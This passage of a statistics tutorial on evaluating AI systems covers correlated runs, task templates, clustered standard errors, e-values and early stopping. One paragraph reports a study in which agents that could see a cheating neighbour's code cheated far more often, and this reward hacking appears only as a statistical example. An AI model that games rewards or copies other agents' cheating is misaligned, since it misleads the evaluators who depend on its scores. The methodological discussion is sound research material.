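| 200 | 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 2 | 125 | 12% |
| 40 | 5 | 59 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 31 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 58% |

As the number of runs per task, K, grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 33 for 20 tasks. Ten runs per task provide nearly all of that, so increasing to a thousand would add the equivalent of only two more independent runs.

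### When the claim is only about these tasks

When a claim is only about the 20 listed tasks, each independent run counts as new evidence, because the variance of the average score is just W/(nK).

Suppose the system passes 114 of the 200 runs (57%), and the null hypothesis is a success rate of 50%. With ρ = 0.6, V is 0.15 and W is 0.10. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the listed tasks, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002, and 8.9 points for the population, which gives about 0.43. Treating the runs as independent draws from the population gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a p-value of 0.048, which is far too small for the population claim and needlessly large for the claim about the listed tasks.

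The runs have to be independent. If the provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request, ten runs provide only as much evidence as one, even for a claim about a single task.

The same reasoning applies to anything else the claim generalises over. An AI agent is a model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed scores on 22 agent benchmarks, many of which used only two or three scaffolds. They estimated reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, scaffold included, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models, because some models do better in some scaffolds than in others. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability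 for models by at most about 0.10. Ranking models independently of the scaffold therefore requires testing them in more scaffolds.

### Rare capabilities

Pooling repeated runs is especially dangerous when the evaluator wants to show that a capability is rare. Suppose a system always solves 5% of the tasks in a population and never solves the others. An evaluator draws ten tasks at random and runs the system 30 times on each. The chance that the system can solve none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, and in that case all 300 runs fail. Since 299 independent failures are enough to rule out a 1% success rate at the 5% level, an evaluator who treats the runs as independent would wrongly clear this system 60% of the time.

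The reason is *Jensen's inequality*, which says that the average of a convex function (one that curves upwards) is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The probability of K straight failures on a task is (1 − p)^K, which is a convex function of p. Hence

average of (1 − p)^K ≥ (1 − p̄)^K.

Consider­ing a system with an average success rate of 5% and 30 runs per task, the probability of failing every run on a task is 0.21 if all tasks are equally difficult. If the system instead always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, the probability for a randomly drawn task is 0.95. With ten randomly drawn tasks, an evaluator who assumes equal difficulty would expect all 300 runs to fail in about two of every ten million evaluations, but this would happen in about 60% of evaluations.

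In the earlier case of a fixed task list, unequal difficulty made it less likely that every run would fail. That still holds here, so the 300 failures rule out an average success rate of 1% or more on those ten tasks. But when the tasks are sampled, every run could also fail because the sample happened to contain only tasks that the system can't do.

A task with success rate p fails all K runs with probability (1 − p)^K, which is never larger than 1 − p. So if the average success rate in the population is p₀ or more, the probability of no successes on n sampled tasks is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ, however many runs each task gets. Because the exponent is the number of tasks, observing no successes on ten tasks rules out only average rates of 26% or more, and ruling out 1% takes 299 different tasks.

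The repeated runs can instead support a claim about the share of tasks that the system solves *at least once in 30 attempts*. Each task then counts as one pass or fail, and ten tasks without a success show that this share is below 26%. This claim is stronger than the same claim about single attempts, and more relevant to misuse, because a malicious user can usually try again.

### How strongly real runs are correlated

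Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. The site's automatic judge scored every program. With the more detailed prompt, the average model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all five runs on 0.596⁵ = 7.5% of them, but it did so on 47.5%. This gap is another example of Jensen's inequality, here applied to successes instead of failures, and it averaged about 34 percentage points across the models.

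Zhou and colleagues then simulated evaluations with the same amounts of variation as three of the models. Nominal 95% intervals that pooled all the runs contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time. When they resampled whole problems in the real data, 12 of the 15 pairs of leaderboard neighbours were statistically indistinguishable.

Agents give more varied results. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) ran most of their systems 64 times per question on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (*PHYSDESIGNBENCH*, 2026) ran one agent three times on 26 engineering design tasks. *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of voice agents, is a counterexample because variation between runs exceeded variation between scenarios on all nine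 of its metrics.

The last column of the table is 1/ρ, the number of independent runs that unlimited runs on one task would be worth.

| Evaluation | ρ | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59–0.95 | 1.05–1.7 |
| GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 |
| FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.50–0.74 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Engineering design (Momeni and colleagues) | 0.93 | 1.1 |
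| Voice agents (*EVA-Bench*) | near 0 to 0.31 | 3.2 or more |

In the programming evaluation, the median limit was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The 78 runs in the engineering evaluation were equivalent to about 27 independent runs, slightly more than the number of tasks. Repeating that evaluation could easily make its results look more precise than they are. On its 16 open-ended tasks, the agent's average score had a standard deviation of only 2 points (out of 100) between runs, but a 95% interval that allows for the choice of tasks extended about 12 points on each side of the average.

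These values can't be assumed to hold for other evaluations. ρ depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, on the system, and on *temperature*, which controls how random a model's outputs are. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 for most models, and expect repeated runs to add more information at higher temperatures. Similar average scores don't imply similar values of ρ either. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies, but the models answered each table question more consistently, and the table questions differed more from one another in difficulty.

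Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if ρ rises as well. That seems wrong as a general rule. If a system's true success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every task, its accuracy has improved, but ρ is 0 both before and after.

The meaning of an intraclass correlation also depends on which groups it compares. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) reports a value of 0.46, where the groups are 432 configurations of an agent, each run five times on each of four scientific tasks. A high value is desirable here because the evaluator wants to measure differences between configurations. At 0.46, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81. Because the groups are configurations rather than tasks, the 0.46 can't be used in a design effect for tasks.

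#### Estimating ρ from a few runs

The tasks' observed averages would differ by chance even if there were no real difference between tasks. With K runs per task, the variance of these averages is V + W/K, so the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of W/K to estimate V. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this correction on comparisons of two models on mathematics questions, where V is small. Without the correction, the estimate of V from five runs per question was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

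Mustahsan and colleagues' formula for V has no such correction, which probably explains a decline they noticed in their estimates of ρ as the number of runs increased. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Leaving out the correction would by itself produce values of about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30. They concluded that hard questions need about 32 runs before ρ stabilizes, but a corrected estimate wouldn't have this bias and might need far fewer.

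### Comparing two systems

Repeated runs help much more when comparing similar systems. If both systems attempt the same tasks, the relevant V is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success rates. Most of the variation in difficulty cancels, as in Miller's paired comparison, but the random variation between runs remains because each system's runs vary independently of the other's.

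Wang measured both parts for pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers. For single models, a simple formula fitted the spread of success rates across questions well, and it implies a ρ of 0.5. Differences between models usually varied more between runs than between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half that due to runs, which corresponds to a ρ below 0.2.

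The most extreme case was a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, evaluated on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The question part was about a sixth of the run part, which gives a ρ of about 0.03. Averaging 36 runs per task would cut the standard error by roughly three-quarters, even for a claim about the population of tasks.

Wang also gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 percentage points for a p-value below 0.05. Either pairing the problems or averaging many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These methods would help less when the systems have different strengths. In the earlier example, where system B always solved one task in 20 and system A had scattered successes elsewhere, extra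 runs could not show how common the tasks B solves are in the population.

A single run per task can be misleading even when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and a 1-point gain about 36. Those run counts are for the same 500 tasks, and a claim about software tasks in general would also have to allow for how the gain varies between tasks.

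### Asking a judge the same question again

Evaluators who grade answers with a language model sometimes have it grade each answer several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much this helps. Seven models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. People had already labelled every answer.

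On the 150 answers from the easier, balanced part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and by the same formula, adding more ratings could never raise that above two. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong answers, so it reflects how consistently a judge repeats its own mistakes. Across the whole benchmark, treating the ten ratings as independent made the standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median.

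The mistake also biases estimates of the judge's accuracy. A common statistical model estimates error rates from how often repeated ratings agree, assuming the ratings are independent once the true answer is known. A judge that repeats the same error ten times therefore looks almost perfect. This model underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. Its nominal 95% interval for how often the judge accepts wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

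A majority vote doesn't solve this either. Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With independent ratings, a majority vote of ten ratings was correct 99.6% of the time. With ρ = 0.9, it was correct 86.5% of the time, the same as a single rating.

Adding ρ to the statistical model helps, but in the simulations it still underestimated the error rate badly when ρ was 0.75 or more. Human labels are a better remedy. For judges that did better than chance, labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. (This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the labelled sample had nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set.)

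### Average within tasks, then test across tasks

For a claim about the population of tasks, the evaluator can average all the runs on each task and treat each average as one observation. If the tasks are independent draws, the averages are independent too, however strongly the runs on one task are correlated, so the evaluator doesn't need to know ρ. If a judge graded each run several times, the evaluator averages those grades first.

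With many tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, gives similar results. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with 99 problems, intervals from this kind of resampling contained the population average about 94% of the time.

Pooling runs can give a very different margin of error from averaging the runs for each task first. Mustahsan and colleagues print a standard error formula that treats all runs as independent. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, it would give a margin of 1.4 percentage points, but the interval they report has a margin of 8.7 points, which matches the one calculated from task averages.

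With few tasks, the betting test from an earlier section gives a finite-sample guarantee, because each task average is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a system passes 140 of 200 runs on 20 tasks, and the null hypothesis is a success rate of 50% or less. If it passes nine out of ten runs on 12 of the tasks and four out of ten on the other eight, a bet of λ = 1 on each task average gives

1.4¹² × 0.9⁸ = 24.4,

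which is above 20, so the test rejects at the 5% level. If the system instead passes every run on 14 tasks and fails every run on six, the capital is 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 4.6, and the test doesn't reject. A binomial test on the pooled runs can't distinguish these cases, and its p-value is below one in ten million in both. In the second case, the repeated runs added nothing to a single run on each task, for which the exact p-value with 14 successes in 20 is 0.058.

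An even simpler option is to use only the first run on each task and apply the exact binomial test. This discards useful information when ρ is low, but very little when ρ is close to 1. The evaluator has to choose which run to use before seeing the scores.

A *mixed model*, which estimates the variation between and within tasks together, can give narrower intervals than either approach, but it requires more assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. In NIST's analysis of 22 AI models, it gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy.

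### Choosing the numbers of tasks and runs

Suppose an evaluator can do B runs in total, split evenly over n tasks, and adding tasks takes no extra money or effort. The variance of the average score is V/n + W/B. Only the first term depends on the number of tasks, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible and run each once. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and V five times as large as W, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

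Writing and checking a new task usually costs more than another run. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money is

K = √(cW/V) = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

For the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a second run of each problem is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If 16 were best, using five would widen the confidence interval by only 1.3%.

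As an example, suppose an evaluator wants 80% power to show that a success rate is above 50% when it is really 60%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With ρ = 0.6 and a large-sample test on the task averages, the options are:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs | Total cost, if a new task costs 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 | 1,639 |
| 3 | 109 | 327 | 1,417 |
| 10 | 95 | 950 | 1,900 |
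| Unlimited | 90 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The cheapest plan here uses three runs per task, close to the 2.6 that the formula gives. No plan works with fewer than 90 tasks. An evaluator who has only 50 can limit the claim to those tasks or aim to detect only a larger effect.

The evaluator needs a value of ρ to make such a plan, and estimating it requires at least two runs per task. In the programming data, pilot estimates from two or three runs on half of the problems differed from the ρ of the other half by about 0.1 on average. A wrong guess makes the evaluation larger or less powerful than intended, but it doesn't affect the false positive rate of a test on the task averages.

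## How can a test allow for tasks and runs that share a source?

Averaging the runs within each task gives independent observations only if the tasks are drawn independently, and often they aren't. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics, contains many variants of each question, built from one template. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and reading tests include several questions about the same passage. A system that misunderstands a template or a passage will tend to fail every task built on it.

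Runs can also share a source other than the tasks. A grader may apply the same mistaken rule to every answer, or a server fault may spoil every run in a session. An agent may keep memory or files from one run to the next, and agents that work together may see one another's results.

### Grouping and influence

Shared templates, passages, graders and sessions create *grouping*, where some scores rise and fall together because they have a common cause, but no run changes another. A statistical model can allow for grouping if the evaluator can label the groups and has enough of them. Memory, leftover files and shared work create *influence*, where the result of one run changes the chance that another succeeds.

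Suppose an agent keeps notes across 20 tasks. One time in ten, it finds a shortcut at the start and passes everything. Otherwise it passes each task with probability 0.444, so its average success rate is 50%. The exact test from the first worked example rejects "at most 50%" after 15 or more successes. If the tasks were independent, it would wrongly reject 2.1% of the time, but here it does so 10.5% of the time. A longer list of tasks wouldn't help, because the shortcut would still carry over to all of them.

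If the claim is about an agent that starts fresh, the evaluator can restore its memory, files and caches to the same state before every run. If the real product keeps its memory, resetting it would test a different system. The evaluator then has to run many sequences of tasks, each starting fresh, and treat each whole sequence as one unit of analysis with one score. The claim then covers only sequences of that length. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains state is not the same system being tested a week later, even if nobody has declared a change.

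*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, and found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. For a claim about how often agents cheat in such networks, each network is one observation, however many agents it contains.

### Clustered standard errors

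For grouped tasks, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for the same problem. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares each group's total. With n scores, the variance of the average is then approximately

(1/n²) × Σ over groups of (the group's total deviation)².

If scores within a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation. To compare two systems, the evaluator applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

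The correction can be large. Using real scores from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on the reading test DROP, 1.88 on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages. With a factor of 1.88, those 2,500 scores give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

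The formula assumes that the groups are independent draws, and it needs many of them. With a single group, the deviations from the overall average always add up to zero, so the estimated standard error is essentially zero. With a few groups it is still too small on average, and it varies a lot by chance. If the groups are the same size and their averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 5% test has these false positive rates:

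| Groups | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

The number of tasks doesn't appear in the table because more tasks per group wouldn't change these rates.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals in a simulation where each group of questions had its own success rate. They drew the overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each group's rate from a beta distribution around it. A second random number, d, set how much the rates varied between groups. The correlation within a group is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6 over their draws of d. With small data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

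As in the simpler simulation, the Bayesian method had an advantage because its prior was the distribution that generated the data. The result is good evidence against using clustered standard errors in small evaluations, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian interval would do as well on real tasks, where nobody knows how the groups' success rates are distributed.

### What concentrating tasks does to real evaluations

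Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources using real results. A small mathematics model attempted 20 variants of each of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, 64 times per variant. Qiu then drew 1,000 simulated evaluations of each design from these results. The designs differed only in the number of templates, and every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels. Each evaluation was used to estimate the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

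| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though the real spread more than tripled. Each problem's score was already an average over attempts, so averaging within tasks did not prevent this failure. With ten templates, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

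Templates explained about three-quarters of the variation between problems, so a second variant of a template added little information. With 20 templates, going from five variants of each to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole templates, worked well with 50 templates but not with ten. Those ten were split across three difficulty levels, which left only three or four to resample at each level.

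#### Repositories instead of templates

Repositories matter much less than templates. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified to simulate evaluations of 40 tasks. For the median system, repositories explained only about 3% of the variation in results. But taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones. With all 40 from one repository, ordinary intervals had 83% coverage. The cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since resampling a single repository always gives the same score.

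Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than taking 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so this design always includes eight of those ten, while a random draw can over-represent a few.

Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small repositories then count as much as large ones. Adjusting the standard error can't correct this bias, but Qiu removed most of it by reweighting the results by task difficulty.

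#### Borrowing the correlation from other data

An evaluation with very few groups can't show how much groups differ, but researchers may be able to estimate this from earlier results. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation ρ from separate pilot data, then multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per source.

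With ten templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Pilot data on 15 other source questions gave ρ = 0.74 and a multiplier of 2.77, which raised the standard error to 9.4 points, close to the true 9.2. Coverage rose to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

This is a good practical fix, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. It assumes that ρ is similar in the pilot and the evaluation, although ρ depends on both the system and the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. For two repositories of 20 tasks each, that range gives multipliers from 1.06 to 1.55.

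The design-effect formula can mispredict the spread before an evaluation. It predicted that the ten-template design would have 2.77 times the standard deviation of the 100-template design, but the measured ratio on held-out questions was 3.52. The 100-template design had drawn a large share of the available templates without replacement, which reduced its variance. Multiplying the variance between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number drawn and T the number available, helped bring the prediction to 3.49. This adjustment is valid only if the evaluator's claim is limited to templates in the pool.

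The correction failed for *pass@16*. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. The corrected pass@16 intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten, probably in part because the pilot estimates of ρ were poor, ranging from 0 to 0.61. A pilot with 16 attempts per problem gives only one pass-or-fail result per problem for pass@16, so it can't separate luck in the attempts from real differences between variants. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, which is still too low.

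Pilot data can also share sources with the evaluation. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates derived from the same 100 original questions. Qiu first split the templates separately at each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in the pilot also ended up in the held-out data. Splitting by original question barely changed the pass@1 results but made the pass@16 correction look worse.

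The formula can fit well even when shared sources aren't the cause of the extra spread. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 questions by subject and difficulty, and the formula again predicted the extra spread fairly well. But that spread came from drawing a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels each time. When Qiu held the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage.

### One summary per group

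For a test with a guarantee, the evaluator can average the scores within each of the independent groups and apply the betting test to these averages, the same method used for tasks in the last section.

Suppose an evaluation has ten templates with ten variants each. The system passes nine variants on each of eight templates and two on each of the other two, for 76 passes in total. The null hypothesis is a success rate of 50% or less.

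| Test | Result | Assumption about the templates |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test on 100 tasks | p-value of about 0.0000001 | Variants of a template are unrelated |
| t-test on template averages | p-value 0.011 | Averages follow a normal distribution |
| Sign-flip test on template averages | p-value 0.012 | Averages are symmetric around 50% |
| Betting test with λ = 1 | e-value 7.2 | Independent draws |

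The binomial p-value is meaningless here. The betting test doesn't reject at the 5% level, and no bet fixed in advance would have reached 20 on these scores. Ten templates are too few for strong evidence unless the evaluator assumes something about the templates that were not drawn.

Averaging the group averages gives every group equal weight, which may not match the claim being tested. To weight every task equally, the evaluator can subtract 0.5 from each score, add up the results within each group, and bet on that total. The largest possible group size then limits the bet, so a few very large groups reduce the test's power.

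#### Flipping the signs of whole groups

In the sign-flip test, the evaluator subtracts 50% from each template's average, then adds up the differences under all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of plus and minus signs. Twelve combinations give a total at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 12/1,024. With G groups, the p-value can't be below 1/2^G, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five groups.

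Flipping the signs of whole groups also corrects paired comparisons for shared sources. If system A wins ten tasks and system B wins none, the one-sided exact McNemar p-value is 1/1,024. But if all ten tasks come from one repository, their signs must flip together, so the p-value is 1/2.

As with single tasks, the test needs symmetry. Suppose a system has a success rate of 55% on ten of every eleven templates and 0% on the rest, for an average of 50%. A sample of ten templates has a 39% chance of including none that the system always fails, and with many variants per template the test then rejects a true null hypothesis.

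*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains that with a fixed number of groups, even a large-sample guarantee requires symmetry, because a few groups can't give a reliable estimate of the variance between them. *Randomization Inference* (2024) relaxes the condition slightly, requiring only that the group summaries approach a symmetric distribution as the data grow. Adding tasks to each group can achieve this if every group has the same underlying success rate, because the remaining noise is then nearly normal. But if the groups are task templates and some are harder than others, adding variants of each template won't make the distribution of difficulty symmetric.

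### Combining results that may be linked

Sometimes the evaluator suspects that tasks or runs are related but can't group them by source. For example, three benchmarks may draw on overlapping collections of code. If each benchmark has its own valid test, the evaluator can combine the test results without knowing how they are related.

E-values make this easy because their average is valid however they depend on one another. Suppose the null hypothesis is that system A is no better than B on any of three benchmarks, and the e-values are 40, 15 and 8. Their average is 21, so the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level and claim that A is better on at least one benchmark.

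*Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that no rule that treats the e-values alike can do better than the average when there is evidence against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and three e-values are 40, 15 and 8, in random order, with probability 1/21, and are all 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1, so each is valid. If a rule combined 40, 15 and 8 into more than 21, their average, its result would have an expected value above 1 and so would not be an e-value.

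Averaging e-values keeps the test valid however the runs are linked, but it makes the null hypothesis harder to reject. This is clearest when the evaluator averages over single runs. If the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most p₀, a run has an e-value of 1/p₀ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average over all runs is the observed success rate divided by p₀. Rejecting at the 5% level requires an average of at least 20. With p₀ = 50%, the average can never exceed 2, so no number of runs is enough to reject. With p₀ = 1%, 20 successes in 100 runs give an average of 20. The evaluator can then reject "at most 1%" even if the runs influenced one another, as long as 1% refers to the average rate over such linked runs.

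P-values are harder to combine. Suppose five graders score the same answers, and tests on their scores give p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* covers several rules that work under any dependence:

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Five times the smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.020 |
| Hommel's rule | 0.046 |
| Twice the average | 0.066 |
| The largest | 0.10 |
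| Fisher's method, for independent p-values only | 0.00002 |

To combine five p-values, Hommel's rule divides each one by its rank (the smallest has rank 1), takes the smallest result, and multiplies it by 5. It then multiplies that by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, to allow for dependence between the p-values. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together, so when all five come from the same answers, it counts those answers five times.

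The evaluator has to choose the rule in advance, and no rule is always best. If all five p-values were 0.02, twice the average would give 0.04 and Bonferroni would give 0.10. When graders score the same answers, their scores will often lead to similar p-values, which favours the average. To claim that the result holds for *every* grader, the evaluator needs to use the largest p-value, which is 0.10 here.

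### Universal inference with linked data

In universal inference, the evaluator fits an alternative to one part of the data, D₁, and computes a likelihood ratio on the other, D₀. Splitting linked tasks at random can break the test's guarantee in two ways. As an extreme example, suppose a system passes either every variant of a template or none, and its true success rate is 50%, as the null hypothesis states. The evaluator draws ten templates with 20 variants each and treats all 200 scores as independent in the likelihood.

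| Method | False positive rate at a nominal 5% level |
|---|---|
| Split each template's variants between D₁ and D₀ | 34% |
| Put whole templates in D₁ or D₀ | 18% |
| Put whole templates in D₁ or D₀, and count each template once | 0.2% |

When both halves contain variants of the same templates, the evaluator can infer the results in D₀ from D₁, so an alternative fitted to D₁ fits D₀ as well as one fitted to D₀ directly. With 30 variants per template instead of 20, the false positive rate would be 75%.

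Splitting by template makes the halves independent, but the likelihood still counts each template in D₀ 20 times. The product of the tasks' likelihood ratios has an expected value of at most 1 only if the tasks are independent. The evaluator therefore has to both split by source and use a valid likelihood for the tasks within D₀.

#### A model of the grouping

For dependent data, Wasserman and colleagues use the likelihood of D₀ given D₁. The test statistic becomes

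U = q̂(D₀ given D₁) / p̂(D₀ given D₁),

where q̂ depends only on D₁, and p̂ is the null distribution that gives D₀ the highest probability after taking D₁ into account. If the true distribution p\* is in the null hypothesis, then for any D₁ the expected value of U is at most

Σ p\*(D₀ given D₁) × q̂(D₀ given D₁)/p\*(D₀ given D₁) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the possible results in D₀. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

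Suppose the success rate is 50% and the correlation between variants of a template is 0.74. If one variant in D₁ passes, another variant of that template in D₀ passes with probability 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.87. A likelihood that assumes independence would still use 0.5. The evaluator usually doesn't know the correlation, so the null hypothesis has to allow every plausible value. The beta distribution that Bowyer and colleagues used for group success rates is one way to model the correlation.

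Only the null model has to describe the grouping correctly, though the test loses some power if the alternative ignores it. If real templates don't follow the null model, for instance because most are either trivial or impossible, the guarantee can fail, as it can with any wrong likelihood.

#### When the dependence within a group is unknown

An evaluator may know how a single score behaves under the null hypothesis but not how scores in a group depend on each other. *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) shows that finite-sample tests are still possible with only this partial knowledge. One simple test averages the likelihood ratios within each group and multiplies the averages across groups. Each average has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, however the scores in the group depend on each other, and the product gives a valid test if the groups are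 independent.

In the earlier test for memorised items, an item scoring 3 had a ratio of 18.8 and an item scoring 0 had a ratio of 0.80. Suppose a template in D₀ has two items of each kind. Multiplying the four ratios gives 226, while averaging them gives 9.8. An evaluator who can't rule out dependence between items from the same template should use 9.8. For pass/fail scores and a fixed null success rate, averaging the ratios within each group is the same as the betting test on group averages.

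#### Groups that cross

Splitting by source isn't always possible. If three graders each score all ten answers, splitting by answer leaves the same graders in both halves, and splitting by grader leaves the same answers in both. MGSM has the same problem if the claim covers languages beyond the ten tested, because every question appears in every language. Network data pose a similar problem, and *Universal Inference for model selection on networks* (2026) notes that their inherent correlation makes hypotheses hard to test.

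Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025), in *Universal inference for variance components*, use the conditional likelihood for such crossed groups, assuming normally distributed scores. When every combination of groups has a score, they replace the scores with particular sums and differences that are independent under the model, and split those. (One displayed definition in the paper fits the alternative to D₀, which would break the guarantee, but the algorithm they describe uses only D₁.)

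Their example has the same structure as a grading experiment. Three operators each measured ten electrical resistors twice, for 60 measurements. In the best-fitting model, differences between operators accounted for 55% of the variance. A bootstrap interval for the standard deviation between operators was 1.2 to 12.3 milliohms, and the universal interval was 2.4 to 78.8 milliohms.

Zhang and colleagues say that, of the four intervals they compared, only theirs is known to be valid. That claim is slightly too strong for this example, because they subtracted the average of all 60 measurements and then treated the true mean as known. The interval's enormous width is still realistic, since three operators are too few to show much about how operators in general differ. Measuring more resistors would hardly narrow the interval, just as scoring more answers would hardly narrow it in an AI evaluation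 with three graders.

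## Can evaluators choose cases and stop after seeing results?

Evaluators can also create dependence by looking at early results before deciding whether to continue or what to test next. They have good reasons to do this when runs are expensive. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when evaluators make choices this way, but some kinds of e-value are.

### Why repeated checking breaks a test

Suppose a system's true success rate is 50%. An evaluator calculates the exact one-sided p-value after every run and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. Five successes in the first five runs would be enough, as would seven in the first eight or nine in the first eleven. With a single test after 20 runs, the false positive rate is 2.1%. Checking after each of the 20 runs raises it to 9.9%, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a false positive.

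The false positive rate rises with the number of checks. For a two-sided large-sample test at the 5% level, it is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and 25% with 20. If the evaluator can keep collecting data and checking indefinitely, it is 100%, because the running average will eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors from the true value.

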